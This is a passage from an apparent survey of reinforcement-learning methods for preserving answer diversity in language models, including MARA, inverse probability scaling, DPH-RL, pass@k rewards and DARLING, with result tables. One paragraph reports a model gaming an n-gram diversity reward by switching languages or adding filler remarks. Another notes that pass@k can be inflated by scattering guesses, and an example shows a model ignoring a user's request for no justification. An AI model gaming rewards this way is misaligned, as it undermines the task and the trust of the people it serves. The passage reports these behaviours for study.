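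GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method by asking Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds, and most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and were just as accurate. The ordinary objective's target keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, which must have drifted there during training.

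The chat experiment's results are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model, then sampled ten replies to each test prompt. They used a classifier to count functionally distinct replies and also measured the average distance between the replies' embeddings.

| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct replies | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
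| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA increased the number of distinct replies but reduced the distance between replies. The standard errors are about 0.25 for the count and 0.009 for the distance, so the fall in distance is better established than the rise in the count. Both changes could be real if the replies fell into more kinds that were closer together. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct replies from this model, so MARA had little collapse to prevent.

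### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues use the policy's current behaviour instead of the reference model. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of an outcome by the probability that the policy now produces it. This cancels the factor p that makes common answers grow faster under the plain gradient. If every outcome has its own logit, the logits change at the rate

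dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rⱼ

The probabilities stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼ, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the four-response example, the rewards add up to 2.6, so A gets a probability of 0.38, B and C get 0.31 each, and D gets zero.

This target depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 8 to every reward would raise D's probability from zero to 23%, but it would not change the ordinary objective's preferences. Many mediocre outcomes can also get more total probability than a few good ones. If three outcomes earn 1 and a thousand earn 0.1, the thousand get 97% of the probability. The method therefore works better with checkers that give wrong answers exactly zero than with reward models.

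In practice, each answer's probability is estimated from a small group of samples. Suppose eight responses contain A five times, B twice and C once, and all three answers are correct. Each A gets a reward of 8/5 = 1.6, each B gets 4, and the single C gets 8, so every distinct answer receives the same total. But an answer with a true probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. It gets no reward in the other groups, and when it appears once, that sample gets a weight of 16. Sinha and colleagues limit such weights by raising any frequency below a set minimum to that minimum. A minimum of 0.2 caps the weight at 5, but it also weakens the correction for rare answers.

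HypoSpace is a set of problems in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence and a program can list them all. A model trained with the method recovered 44% of the valid hypotheses about cause and effect, compared with 16% for GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 10% for Boolean rules. The 44% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. The method recovered 18% with groups of four and between 26% and 35% with groups of 32, so the gain depends heavily on the settings.

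Both groups also trained models that propose drug molecules, using the same two reward functions, but they got very different results from the standard algorithm, REINVENT. On the harder task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80 within 5,000 evaluations with their method, and about one with REINVENT. In the experiments of GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find a hundred. The gap that Sinha and colleagues report may therefore be due more to a badly performing baseline than to their method.

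### Penalties that rehearse old answers

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the rewards and change the penalty. They argue that the reverse KL narrows the policy, and they propose divergences reputed to cover the whole reference distribution. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the original model attempt each training problem eight times, then separates the problems it solves nearly every time from the rest. The model trains on the harder problems with ordinary rewards and no KL penalty. On the easier ones, it receives only a penalty for moving away from the original model's stored correct answers.

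With the forward KL, the penalty for a stored answer a is ln π₀(a) − ln π(a). Only the second term changes during training, so minimizing the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a set of database queries. Spider contains queries from other domains, and "top choice" means always taking the most probable token.

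| Training | Bird, top choice | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| The same, with reward and penalty on all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the direction of the divergence does not by itself determine how much diversity the model keeps. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger on mathematics, which the training did not include. The model averaged 61.0% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% before training.

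These gains seem to come more from the model retaining skills it already had than from varied answers to the same problem. When DPH-RL stores one correct answer per problem, the forward KL penalty on that problem is smallest if the policy always gives that answer. This protects the model's ability to solve the problem but not its other ways of solving it. The comparison also changes more than the direction of the KL, because DPH-RL uses stored answers and exempts hard problems from the penalty.

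Only the version that applied a penalty to every problem beat the original model's pass@16 on Bird, and its top choice was less accurate than GRPO's. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in methods that weaken or replace the usual KL penalty. Their gains in pass@k often come with unstable training or a lower pass@1.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A reward can also apply to a set of responses. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) give each group of k responses the reward of its best member. In their first version, every member receives the group's advantage, so a wrong answer gains credit by appearing beside a right one. To test whether this misplaced credit was itself useful, they gave 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers a positive reward in ordinary training, and the model got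 worse as the percentage rose.

Their final version averages over every possible group of k among the N sampled responses. If W of them are wrong, the average group reward is

G = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

and each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − G)/G). The wrong answers share an equal and opposite total, so none has a positive advantage. The table compares this with GRPO for eight responses and k = 4.

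| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | pass@4, right | pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

Once five of the eight responses to a problem are right, every group of four contains a right answer and the problem has no further effect. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model seldom solves, as Yuan and colleagues also recommend for avoiding overtraining.

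Pass@k rewards variety when the model is unsure, but not variety among right answers. On any single prompt, it depends only on the chance of being right, so a policy that always gives the same right answer gets the maximum score. But in the earlier case where A is right on 60% of problems and B on the rest, always giving A scores 60% on both pass@1 and pass@8, while choosing evenly between them lowers pass@1 to 50% and raises pass@8 to 99.6%. This hedging helps a user who can check the answers and hurts one who takes the first reply. If a checker tests only the final answer, the model can also raise pass@k by spreading its guesses over the plausible answers without reasoning any better.

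Chen, Qin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| pass@k reward | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| pass@k reward, then ordinary reward | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The smaller model improved on both pass@1 and pass@k, while the larger one lost a little pass@1 and gained a little pass@k. Much of the smaller model's improvement with two-stage training, compared with pass@k training alone, came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The second stage also added more training. In a separate comparison, an entropy bonus did worse than pass@k training at all three coefficients tested, and the largest could make the model collapse.

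### Paying for answers that differ

To value variety among good answers, a reward needs some way to recognise it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduce DARLING, which uses a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it, and its reward is

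quality × diversity

If every response in the earlier group of five As, two Bs and one C has a quality of 1, each A gets a reward of 0.43 because it differs from three of the other seven responses. Each B gets 0.86, and the C gets 1. Because quality and diversity are multiplied, a response with a quality of 0 gets no reward however unusual it is, whereas adding the two scores would reward it for being different.

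The average diversity of a response is 1 minus its probability. With no KL penalty and a separate logit for each response, training settles where every response that keeps a nonzero probability has the same product of reward and average diversity. The table shows where each objective leads in the four-response example with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, assuming training reaches its target.

| Objective | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
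|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00001 | 1.7 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.000004 | 3.0 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Best of k responses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 2.9 |

On open-ended prompts, GRPO cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's distinct replies from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING left it at 5.49. DARLING also won more quality comparisons, with 55% against GRPO's 49% on one benchmark. Part of the difference in variety arose because DARLING does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, a step that magnifies tiny differences between similar scores. With that division restored, DARLING's count fell to 3.35. The classifier used in training was trained on the same human judgements as the benchmark's classifier, so the count is not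 an independent test.

On mathematics problems, DARLING can be evaluated without the classifier. Across four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 61.0% on pass@128 when trained with DARLING and 53.4% when trained with GRPO. Its pass@1 averaged 26.9% with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING's gains over GRPO were 10.2 points on pass@128 and 1.9 points on pass@1.

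A diversity reward encourages whatever its measure counts as different. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. In mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's. The classifier is harder to exploit, but one of their examples shows a subtler problem. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is necessary. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three different shops in four replies, but adds a long justification to each despite the user's request.

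### Recovering variety after training

Developers can try to make a narrow model's answers more varied without more reward training. Zhou and Li compared several ways of doing this on the late PPO checkpoint of their Countdown experiment, with 64 samples for each of 100 puzzles. One was to raise the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1. Another was to average the weights of layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50, when the model was less accurate but more varied. A third was to draw half the samples from the late checkpoint and half from the step 50 checkpoint.

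| Change | pass@1 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Temperature of 1 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Mixed weights in layers 20 to 28 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples from each checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Raising the temperature recovered little diversity and reduced accuracy somewhat. Mixing the two checkpoints' weights produced 37% more solutions without reducing accuracy (the rise in pass@1 is within the margin of error). Sampling from both checkpoints produced the most solutions, but half the attempts then came from the weaker model. Mixing weights looks like the best choice for a user who wants one good answer and some variety, though the evidence comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle. Mixing also requires a developer to have saved an early checkpoint.

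Changing the temperature did not eliminate the difference between objectives in chat either. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that DARLING offered better combinations of quality and variety than GRPO for both sizes of Llama model.

When many good answers are available in advance, a model can learn them directly by imitation. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown solutions from a program that lists every solution to a puzzle. The model found 47% of the valid solutions to new puzzles when trained on one solution per puzzle, and 77% when trained on eight. One of these fine-tuned models found 71% of the solutions with a pass@1 of 33%, while the late GRPO checkpoint found 27% with a pass@1 of 43%.
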